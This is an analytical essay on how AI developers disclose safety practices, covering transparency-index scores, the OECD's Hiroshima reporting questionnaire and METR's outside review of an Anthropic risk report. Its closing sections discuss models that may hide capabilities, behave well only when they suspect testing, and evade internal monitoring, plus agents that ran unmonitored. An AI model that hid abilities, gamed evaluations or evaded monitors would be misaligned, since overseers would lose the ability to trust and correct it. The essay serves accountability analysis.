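Companies scored worst on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 at zero. These figures count Palantir as a zero, but the detailed scores give it full marks, which would raise the average to 23%. Leaving Palantir out seems fairest, and gives an average of 18%, with 10 of 15 companies at zero.

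Some of those zeros are less alarming because Meta and IBM let anyone download the weights of their main models, which leaves little reason to steal them. Security still matters for models that such companies have not released, which the promise also covered.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may lack the safeguard, or it may have one that it hasn't disclosed or has described too vaguely. The researchers may also have missed the relevant document. Wang and colleagues note that companies often take pages down or bury them several layers deep in their websites.

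*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how often searchers miss published information. Its team searched for public information about six companies and had an AI agent do the same search. On average, the agent found relevant information that the team had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators per company, and the team found information that the agent had missed on eight. Because even a specialist team can miss this much, "no relevant evidence found" is weak evidence that a company published nothing, and weaker evidence that it did nothing.

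Companies can also have good reasons for saying little about security. An attacker would benefit from knowing which software guards the weights, which employees can access them and what behaviour triggers an alarm. Knowing only that a company has a programme to detect insider threats would help an attacker much less. At least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that others could disclose more without harming their security.

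The 2025 Index asked companies what they did to prevent theft of their model weights, and eight of 13 disclosed enough to earn the point. Wan and colleagues say that some companies made new disclosures because of the Index. IBM earned the point, but it had scored zero on weights in the White House study, even though it sold related security services to its clients. IBM could have introduced the safeguards between the two studies, but it seems more likely that it already had them and had never been asked to describe them.

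So a zero on protecting weights should lower a reader's opinion of a company only a little. Eight companies also scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Those zeros are stronger evidence that the practice is missing, because a reward scheme works only if outsiders know about it, and a company has no obvious reason to hide one.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model on which developers can build other products. The Index, run from Stanford University, scores each developer on 100 indicators, giving one point for each fact the developer discloses about its main model. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the data, computing power and other resources that went into the model. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and risks, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

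Two members of the team score every indicator separately, and in 2025 they agreed 89% of the time. The company then sees its draft score and can correct mistakes or publish more information. This stage raised scores by almost ten points on average in 2025. A company can therefore raise its score noticeably within weeks by changing only what it tells the public.

| Edition | Companies scored | Who gathered the information | Average score | Highest score |
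|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The Index team | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 companies themselves, the team for the other 6 | 41 | 95 |

Scores were low from the start. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported that the best companies scored between 47 and 54 in 2023, while the worst scored 12.

The rise in 2024 came largely from a change of method. The team asked 19 developers to file their own reports, and 14 did so, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). In response to this request, companies disclosed information that had not been public before, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of it was important, such as how much computing power they had used in training, but some was easy to give. For example, several companies merely clarified that they had not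 used human labour to create training data.

The December 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* appears to be the latest, judging by the project's website. Other researchers have begun to reuse its questions. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) uses 24 of them to examine what developers disclose about the first and largest stage of training. It covers the documents for 41 models or groups of models that developers had released by late August 2026.

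### Why the average fell in 2025

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reported that the average score dropped by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, and noted that the criteria had changed. The set of companies had also changed, and that change accounts for most of the drop.

The nine companies that appear in both editions scored only about six points lower on average in 2025. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22 points. Without them the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the overall fall. About three more points of the fall come from the loss of five developers, including Microsoft and Stability AI, that as a group had scored above average in 2024.

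The 2024 average was also inflated because it covered only companies that had agreed to take part. In 2025 the team contacted 23 companies, and only seven agreed to file a report. The team scored six of the others anyway, choosing them for their importance. The 2025 average therefore represents the industry better, but it is hard to compare with the 2024 average.

Less cooperation also lowered the scores of some repeat companies. All nine filed their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. Companies that filed their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for those whose reports the team prepared. Some of this gap is because a company can reveal facts that no outsider could find. But the companies that did not file were also less open in general. On six indicators that anyone can check from public material, such as whether the weights are available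 to download, they averaged 3.5 points, compared with 4.6 for those that filed.

Among the seven companies that filed in both years, the average score fell by only a point or two. Five of them scored lower, but the other two almost offset those losses. IBM rose from 64 to 95, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72.

The indicators had also become harder. The Index's founders had planned from the start to revise them as the field changed, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), but the 2025 edition was the first to do so. Nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the rest came from changing, splitting or merging old ones. Previously, a developer could earn a point by describing a language model's capabilities as little more than "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. A few changes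 made the indicators easier, such as asking for only the five largest sources of data instead of all of them.

Even so, some companies did disclose less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. For its newer model, Meta gave the type of chip used for training and the total hours of use, but no longer the number of chips.

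One of OpenAI's cuts is more relevant to safety. The system card for GPT-4 explained how reviewers and automated systems detected misuse, and how the company warned, suspended or banned users. The card for o3, the model scored in 2025, gave much less detail about this. The passage that Wan and colleagues quote mentions only that the model could decline to generate an image if a request might break the rules.

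Meta's total fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI's from 49 to 35. Both companies filed their own reports in both years, so non-participation cannot explain the drop. Harder questions probably explain some of it, but both companies also stopped publishing some facts they used to disclose. Mistral fell furthest, from 55 to 18, but it had also stopped filing reports, and its main model was no longer available for anyone to download.

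The evidence for a decline at particular companies is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a collapse across the industry. A fairer test would compare the nine repeat companies on the nine unchanged indicators, which requires checking only 81 answers per year. Wan and colleagues looked at how these answers changed, but they give examples rather than a total.

### What developers disclose least

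Developers disclose the least about their training data. Companies earned an average of 15% of the available points for describing its basic properties, such as its size and the languages it contains, and eight of the 13 earned none. They did little better on how people use their models (25%), the computing power used in training (26%) and the models' effects after release (29%). They averaged 69% both for information about how they release models and for their rules on acceptable use.

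The pattern in safety testing is more worrying. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and published the results at the time. Eight listed the safeguards they had trained into the model, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how well theirs worked. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

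Companies sometimes explain why they withhold information. Anthropic gave the same statement for 27 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that keeping it private protected its competitive position. Google gave more specific reasons, including concerns that details of training data could help someone poison the data and that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods. Economists call such harms disclosure costs and use them to explain why an honest company might stay silent. But Anthropic's statement would fit almost any secret, so readers can't use it to judge whether disclosure would cause real harm.

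Wan and colleagues argue that the large differences between companies show that openness is mostly a choice. IBM earned all 34 points for the resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM's score shows that such disclosure is possible, but IBM estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at only $10 million, and its business customers want to know what they are buying. A company competing to build the most capable model may lose much more by publishing the same facts. Developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models that probably used the most.

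The EU's AI Act may make developers disclose some of this information, because it requires them to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues expected this to raise scores from 2026. The effects of models after release are also getting closer attention. Partnership on AI reviewed how 13 providers document these effects, drawing on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

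### How far the scores reflect conduct

Six companies appear in both projects, and their scores depend heavily on what the researchers asked.

| Company | White House commitments, to end of 2024 | Transparency Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 35 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 46 |
| Google | 77% | 41 |
| Amazon | 67% | 39 |
| Meta | 67% | 31 |
| IBM | 53% | 95 |

Of the six companies, IBM ranks last on the White House commitments but first by a wide margin on the Index. OpenAI leads on the commitments but is second to last on the Index. The scores cover different periods, but the rankings differ mainly because a third of the Index's points concern resources such as data and computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most three of those 34 points.

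For someone interested in safety, the Index's scores on risks and safeguards are more useful than its total. On the five indicators about risks, OpenAI and Anthropic each earned 60%, compared with an average of 32%. On the five about safeguards built into the model, they each earned 80%, compared with an average of 37%. A developer could gain 16 points by disclosing how it acquired its training data, what the model cost to build, and the energy use, water use and carbon emissions of its training, without telling readers anything more about whether the model was dangerous.

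Some points are fairly direct evidence of conduct. Anyone can check whether a company has released its weights, and a security researcher can report a flaw to find out whether a reward scheme pays. But many points depend on the company's own description of what happens inside it. OpenAI's point for AccessManager shows that OpenAI described a system for restricting access. Checking whether the system keeps the wrong people out would require examining its permissions and logs.

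A company can also earn a point while acting in ways that work against the promise. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although they note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company's other actions contradicted them.

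The scores also don't show that the White House commitments changed what companies did, because Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, after it had signed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, their high scores may mostly reflect things they would have done and published anyway.

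## The G7's reporting questionnaire for AI developers

The G7 governments, unlike the White House, have set up regular reporting, called the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework. It is much like the Global Compact's reporting. An organisation commits to a code of conduct, answers a standard questionnaire about how it applies the code, and must update its answers every year. The OECD runs the scheme and publishes the answers.

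### From a code of conduct to 39 questions

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its May 2023 summit in Japan and adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI by the end of that year. The code lists 11 actions, including identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), G7 ministers committed in March 2024 to monitoring how companies applied the code, and the OECD designed the questionnaire in response. The OECD piloted it that summer, with feedback from industry, academics and civil society, and launched the finished version in February 2025.

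The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* sets out the original 39 questions in seven sections. The sections cover identifying risks, managing risks and keeping systems secure, publishing information about AI systems, governance and incidents, labelling AI content, safety research, and benefits to society.

Only one question had a yes-or-no answer (whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks). The others had blank boxes, and some combined several questions. The security question had five parts, including how the organisation limits access to unreleased model weights and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. A company could answer all 39 questions fully without disclosing a test result or a number of incidents.

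### What the OECD checks

According to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD checks that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that its links work. The OECD does not assess whether the answers are true, though the organisation must attest that they are accurate to the best of its knowledge.

An organisation that submits a report can appear, with its logo, under the "HAIP Brand" on the OECD's website. The OECD may remove an organisation that goes more than a year without completing the questionnaire, ignores a request for further information, gives inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with its own report. The Global Compact has no such penalty for an inaccurate COP, so as written, the OECD's rules are stricter. But the OECD does not check the answers, so someone else would have to find the discrepancy and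 tell the OECD.

An organisation that never files faces no penalty. The OECD keeps no public list of organisations that owe a report and has no equivalent of the "non-communicating" label. Outsiders have to work out for themselves which developers have not filed.

### Who filed and who came back

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, as its *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced. A twentieth followed in May, and in September *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito) analysed those 20. Five more organisations filed by the end of the year, bringing the first round to 25. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page now wrongly describes the September paper as an analysis of all 25. The last five reports came out after the paper.

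OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all filed reports in April 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies, including Amazon, that had committed to take part when the scheme launched. The other 12 had all filed by the end of April, but Amazon's report did not appear until 31 October, more than six months after the deadline.

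Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek were still missing from the OECD's public list at the end of November 2026. DeepSeek probably could not have filed, since only organisations from certain countries are eligible and China does not appear to be one of them. Meta and xAI were eligible, and the effort can't have put them off, because a Korean preparatory school and three firms with fewer than ten employees filed. But Meta filed its own reports for the Transparency Index in 2024 and 2025, so its absence from the OECD's list doesn't show a general refusal to answer questions and is weak evidence about its safeguards.

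By the same date, 16 of the 25 first-round organisations had filed again, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and apparently Google. The latest reports from the other nine, which included Amazon, SoftBank and AI21 Labs, were all more than a year old. The OECD still displayed them, and only the publication date showed their age.

Most of the organisations that filed again were also late. Fourteen of the 16 had first filed between February and April 2025 and did not file again until June 2026 at the earliest. They had a reasonable excuse, because the OECD was rewriting the questionnaire and did not release the new version until the end of May. The OECD's rules also require organisations to complete the questionnaire at least every 12 months, but in its announcements it only invites or encourages them to.

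The 64% return rate is not directly comparable with the 38% of Global Compact members that met the Compact's first deadline. The 25 organisations had all filed once before, while many of the Compact's members had only made a pledge.

### What the OECD found in the first reports

Perset and Fialho Esposito found that organisations used a wide range of methods to identify risks, and that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarises their paper, adds that companies selling to consumers tended to publish model or system cards, while those selling to businesses mostly disclosed information through contracts. Larger firms were testing watermarks and similar tools for marking AI content, but few organisations had adopted them.

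The paper also found that larger technology firms focused more on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. This is plausible because OpenAI has more reason than a small consultancy to test whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. But the analysis used the organisations' own descriptions, and large firms have more people to write them, so the finding is better evidence of what these firms report than of how well their evaluations work.

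Reports from twenty volunteers cannot establish the OECD summary's conclusion that transparency is becoming "a norm, not an exception", especially when two of the best-known American developers did not take part.

### Why the reports were hard to compare

Bogen and colleagues, most of them at the Brookings Institution or the Center for Democracy and Technology, two US policy organisations, reviewed the 24 reports available by late November 2025. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten also gave details of specific models, and one focused on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI, six wrote mainly as users of other companies' AI, and the rest took mixed or other approaches. A customer comparing two suppliers might therefore find details of a particular model in one report and only a description of company practices, such as an ethics committee,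 in the other.

Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were piloting. They described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or other figures that would show whether it worked. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which amounted to "Does your organization do X?" *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) also attributed the wide variation partly to the lack of structure.

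The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and their length had little to do with company size. In the annex, Bogen and colleagues list Microsoft's report at 60 pages, OpenAI's at 30, Google's at 28 and Anthropic's at 10. MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, wrote 22 pages. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail in the questionnaire than they could because they prefer to direct readers to documents they control.

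Google, Microsoft and Amazon all filed reports and all donate to Brookings, and one author has since joined Amazon's cloud business. If these connections influenced the criticism, they probably softened it.

### The same questions, answered by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both published their first answers on 15 April 2025. The table compares four answers from OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) and Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

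| What the OECD asked | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How do you classify risks? | Describes "High" and "Critical" capability levels and when each requires safeguards | Refers readers to its Transparency Hub |
| Do you keep records of how you dealt with incidents? | Yes: investigation logs, reviews of root causes, and records for audits | Refers readers to its Transparency Hub |
| Do you share information about incidents, including publicly? | Yes, "when appropriate" | Refers readers to its Transparency Hub, and mentions an agreement within the Frontier Model Forum |
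| Do you have an insider threat programme? | Yes, with a "dedicated insider threat team" | Refers readers to its Transparency Hub |

OpenAI's answer on risk thresholds is clear, but it adds almost nothing to the safety framework that OpenAI had already published. It repeats the framework's rules that a model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and that one at the "Critical" level needs them before OpenAI develops it any further. The answer does not place any of OpenAI's models at either level.

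OpenAI's answer on incidents is less informative than it looks, because almost any large software company with a security certificate could describe the same logs and reviews. OpenAI wrote that it tracks "significant" reported incidents, but did not explain what counts as significant or how many there had been. Readers therefore can't tell whether it has two serious incidents a year or two hundred.

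OpenAI's answer about insider threats is more useful. When Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments, they found no public evidence of an insider-threat programme at OpenAI up to the end of 2024. Less than four months later, OpenAI said it had one. It may have created the programme in between, but it seems more likely that the programme already existed and OpenAI disclosed it because the OECD asked. OpenAI also said that only people whose roles require it can access unreleased model weights. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed either statement, but both are specific enough for an auditor to check.

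Anthropic answered more than 30 of the 39 questions only by referring readers to other pages, mostly its Transparency Hub, a part of its website about its models and voluntary commitments. The hub may contain more detail than OpenAI's answers, and linking to it saves Anthropic from maintaining two versions of the same text, so these referrals are not necessarily evasive. Some of Anthropic's direct answers were specific. For example, it stated that all new staff learn about its safety framework when they join.

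A company can change the web pages its report links to at any time. A reader who wants to know how Anthropic described its handling of incidents in April 2025 may find only the current description, with no sign of what has changed. The OECD checks that links work, but a working link can lead to a rewritten page. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer within the questionnaire itself, even if they have to copy and paste. This would take Anthropic perhaps a day and would leave a dated record that outsiders could compare with its later reports.

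### What the organisations say they gained

Several organisations told the OECD that completing the questionnaire had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. The *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications presents these benefits as evidence that the scheme is useful for more than transparency.

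This is believable, because to answer a question about incident records, someone has to find out who keeps them, and in a large company that may be two departments or none. But the organisations reporting these benefits had all chosen to take part and had good reason to describe the exercise as worthwhile. They would also get much of the benefit from filling in the form even if the OECD never published it, so the benefit does little to answer the complaint that outsiders cannot use the reports.

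Companies also wrote for different readers. The OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework* identifies five main audiences, including international bodies and policymakers, from interviews with 11 of the first 19 organisations. Some organisations used their report to show governments that they supported international norms, while others were preparing for regulation or reassuring customers. A report written to win a government's approval will probably not contain the test results that a safety researcher wants.

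The participants strongly objected to anyone ranking their reports, because a ranking could penalise honesty and discourage others from joining. Their concern is reasonable because nobody checks the answers, so a company that admitted a weakness might rank below one that wrote confidently about a system it barely used. However, some participants want a commercial benefit. The OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* presents Salesforce's view that the scheme can help companies compete. The scheme can only do so if customers can tell a good report from a bad one, which requires the comparisons that participants dislike. Bogen and colleagues add that companies may resist better comparisons that would expose gaps in their practices.

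Few people may be reading the reports. About half of the 110 respondents to Bogen and colleagues' survey had heard of the scheme but did not know it in detail. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels on relevant topics, so the wider public probably knows even less. This is a serious weakness because the scheme relies on outsiders to check the reports.

### Version 2.0

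The OECD launched a revised questionnaire on 28 May 2026, mainly to attract smaller organisations. According to the OECD (2026), the new version distinguishes between organisations that develop models, build applications or use AI, so that each can focus on the questions most relevant to it. It also covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for a description (OECD, *Inside AI risk management*).

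These changes follow some of the advice from Bogen and colleagues, who had also suggested adding quantitative measures and asking which parts of a report had been independently audited. The OECD mentions neither in its announcement. Bogen and colleagues had also proposed a separate, lighter questionnaire for smaller organisations so that the OECD would not have to lower its expectations for everyone else, but the OECD simplified the main questionnaire instead.

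| | First round, 2025 | Version 2.0, to end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports published | 25 | 35 |
| From organisations new to the scheme | 25 | 19 |
| From French organisations | 0 | 10 |
| Named organisations that pledged to file and did | 13 of 13 | 20 of 55 |
| Largest frontier developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, apparently Google |

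The number of reports has grown, but the newcomers add little information about frontier AI. Cohere is the only well-known developer of large language models among them. The others include the Paris transport operator RATP and the freelance marketplace Malt. More than half of the newcomers are French, and France held the G7 presidency when the OECD launched the new version in Paris. Nine of the first 24 reports came from Japan, which started the process during its own presidency. This suggests that companies join partly because their government encourages them to.

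The pledges were also a less reliable guide to who would file this time. Amazon and Mistral promised to complete the new questionnaire, but neither had done so by the end of November. They could still file, since the OECD accepts reports at any time. Its next analysis will include those it receives by 15 January 2027. Anthropic filed even though it was not on the published list of pledges.

The new format makes it easier to count how many organisations report a given practice. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the first 31 organisations to use Version 2.0 build or deploy AI agents. Of those 26 organisations, 20 (77%) described or reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight (31%) described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach.

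These percentages count a transport operator the same as OpenAI. Six of the 26 organisations reported no specific practices for identifying agent risks, and the 77% figure for those that did would be the same if the six included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. That is very unlikely, but anyone quoting the percentage as evidence about "leading AI developers" would need to check those companies' public reports first.

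Filing may also become easier for companies that operate in Europe. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, found that 80% of the new questions relate to requirements under the EU's AI Act and its code of practice. Of those, 58% aligned at least partly, or just under half of all the questions. A developer that has already gathered this evidence for the EU could reuse much of it in a public report. Filing would then be a weaker sign of the developer's commitment, because it would take little effort, but a refusal to file would be harder to excuse.

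Whether the simpler form has made reports shallower depends on what each company would otherwise have written. A small firm that once described its testing in three paragraphs might now tick a box and add one sentence. The largest developers had less depth to lose, since Anthropic, for example, had already filled the blank boxes mostly with references to its website. A tick box at least requires a yes or no that stays in the dated report. The best test would be to compare each company's 2025 and 2026 answers question by question, which is now possible for the 16 organisations that have published both.

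## An AI developer's risk report examined by outsiders

Readers have only Anthropic's word for the answers it gave the OECD, but an outside group has reviewed part of the company's August 2026 risk report. METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, read the internal version of the report, including examples withheld from the public one, and reviewed the section on misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic had reached the right conclusion, but it had a much lower opinion of the reasons Anthropic gave.

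### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic published the report on 14 August, and it covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. It attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

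The misalignment section mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable model called Model 2. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily, but the company has no plans to release it. Because the public cannot test Model 2, the report was almost the only public evidence about the most capable system it covered.

Anthropic first argues that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. It then argues that undetected misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely, and that the expected harm is low both from misalignment it already knows about and from undetected misalignment that appears only in certain circumstances. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. These include automated monitoring of what models do inside the company, reviews of code changes, and sandboxes.

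Anthropic offers four pieces of evidence against pervasive misalignment: experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to be adversarial, an examination of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. It says that each, taken alone, makes such misalignment "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely". Several modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose each result is three times as likely from an aligned model as from a misaligned one. Four independent results would together cut the odds of misalignment by a factor of 81, but if a misaligned model could produce all four with the same trick, they would cut the odds only by a factor of three.

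Anthropic lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested could pass this year's tests, and its predecessors could have passed last year's in the same way. Examining the training process would be less vulnerable to this problem.

The section also includes Claude's own review of the assessment. Claude may well spot gaps in an argument, but if it were misaligned, its judgment of its own alignment would be unreliable.

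### What the public version left out

Anthropic published bad news as well as good. The most serious disclosure, according to The Next Web, was that filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on some contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, picks out several more, including that AI agents with access to sensitive resources had in one instance run unmonitored. These disclosures are some evidence that Anthropic was trying to be candid, since a company that cared only about its image would have left them out.

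The report's disclosures are weaker evidence about what the developer withheld. Milgrom's rational buyer assumes that an omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported, and here the worst one reported was fairly bad. That assumption may be unfair to a developer that redacts for security reasons, but readers of the public version cannot tell whether security was the reason.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) concluded, based on examples withheld from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too confident in one of the main safeguards.

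This does not mean that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, since detailed examples of monitoring failures could help people, and perhaps future models, evade monitoring. But examples of monitoring that worked are usually safer to publish, so even a developer that redacts purely for security will tend to publish a flattering selection.

A developer could correct much of this without revealing the examples. It could state next to each redaction whether the missing material would make the safeguard look better or worse, and have a reviewer who has seen the material confirm the statement. A statement such as "We have withheld examples that would lower your confidence in our monitoring" would help an attacker very little.

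Anthropic had already shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier report with METR, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The new element in October 2026 was a public statement that the withheld material pointed to an unfavourable conclusion.

### A correct conclusion with weak support

METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that the methods behind the rating would detect a higher risk.

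That last doubt most weakens the report as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer's models are dangerous, and that a developer with safe models would publish a "low" rating 95% of the time. If the developer's methods would also produce a "low" rating for 80% of dangerous models, the rating reduces the reader's estimate only from 10% to about 9%. If the methods would do so for only 10% of dangerous models, the same rating reduces the estimate to about 1%.

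It also matters why the risk is low. As a simplification, the risk of catastrophe is the chance that an AI model could cause one, times the chance that it would try if it could, times the chance that the safeguards would then fail. In the invented figures below, two developers have the same risk for different reasons.

| | Developer A: limited model | Developer B: well-behaved, well-monitored model |
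|---|---|---|
| Chance the model could cause a catastrophe | 2% | 50% |
| Chance it would try, if it could | 10% | 1% |
| Chance the safeguards would then fail | 50% | 20% |
| Risk today | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Risk if the next model certainly could | 5% | 0.2% |

Both developers could honestly report the same low risk today. But if their next models are fully capable of causing a catastrophe and nothing else improves, Developer A's risk rises fiftyfold while Developer B's doubles. According to METR's explanation, Anthropic is closer to Developer A. This kind of rating goes out of date as soon as the company has a substantially better model, which may be well before its next risk report.

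The main reason for agreeing with the rating is the models' apparently limited capability. That reason becomes much weaker if the models have hidden capabilities, a possibility that Anthropic's own list of limitations leaves open.

Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had found a similar mismatch when it reviewed the February risk report's argument that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

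METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public reports that the model had automated research in a key field. METR then published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what METR objected to before Anthropic revised the report.

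Checking whether developers' conclusions turned out to be right is a poor way to score them on the risk of rare disasters. Anthropic would have received full marks both times, but a company that did no testing and reported "very low" risk twice a year would also be right every time until a disaster happened.

### A number just below the threshold

The August report's section on automated research shows that a public statement can be accurate and still omit what readers most need. Anthropic thinks self-improving AI might become a problem roughly when the company's progress is twice as fast as it was before AI began speeding it up. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its progress significantly but had not yet doubled it.

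*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the internal version was more specific. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the internal figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

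METR was right about the wording "less than two", which is true of both 1.1 and 1.97, although only 1.97 should worry someone watching for a threshold at two. Anthropic did, however, also say publicly that it had become less confident that it was below the threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the July models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already.

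### What METR could see and publish

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. This let them find gaps in the argument and read the withheld examples, but they relied on Anthropic's account of its own evidence. If staff had left a monitoring failure out of the internal report too, the reviewers would have missed it.

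Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its feedback, none of which affected the conclusions. Anthropic allowed the phrase "far from adequate" into print, which suggests that it wasn't using its veto to suppress embarrassing criticism. But the veto still weakens the evidence, because readers can't know whether it blocked a harsher review of another report, and reviewers who want future access may soften their language without being asked.

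METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes its November work on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had much better access for this work, but that did not mean the public saw more.

| | Misalignment, 20 October | Research speed-up, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | The internal report, scores for unreleased models, training data on progress, and interviews with researchers |
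| Anthropic's control over publication | Could veto or redact the review | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic said these redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, especially for anyone who worries that AI development is already too fast. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew where the gaps were. But the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal, and METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

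Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly to the October review, but it did respond to the November assessment. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety framework, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

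Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a building with some AI developers' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

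METR's later reviews don't seem written to please, which somewhat weakens the first objection. They don't answer the third objection. METR needs Anthropic's consent to see anything and cannot stop the company from using or releasing a model. The US nuclear industry's own inspectors could at least take their findings to a regulator with the power to shut down a plant.

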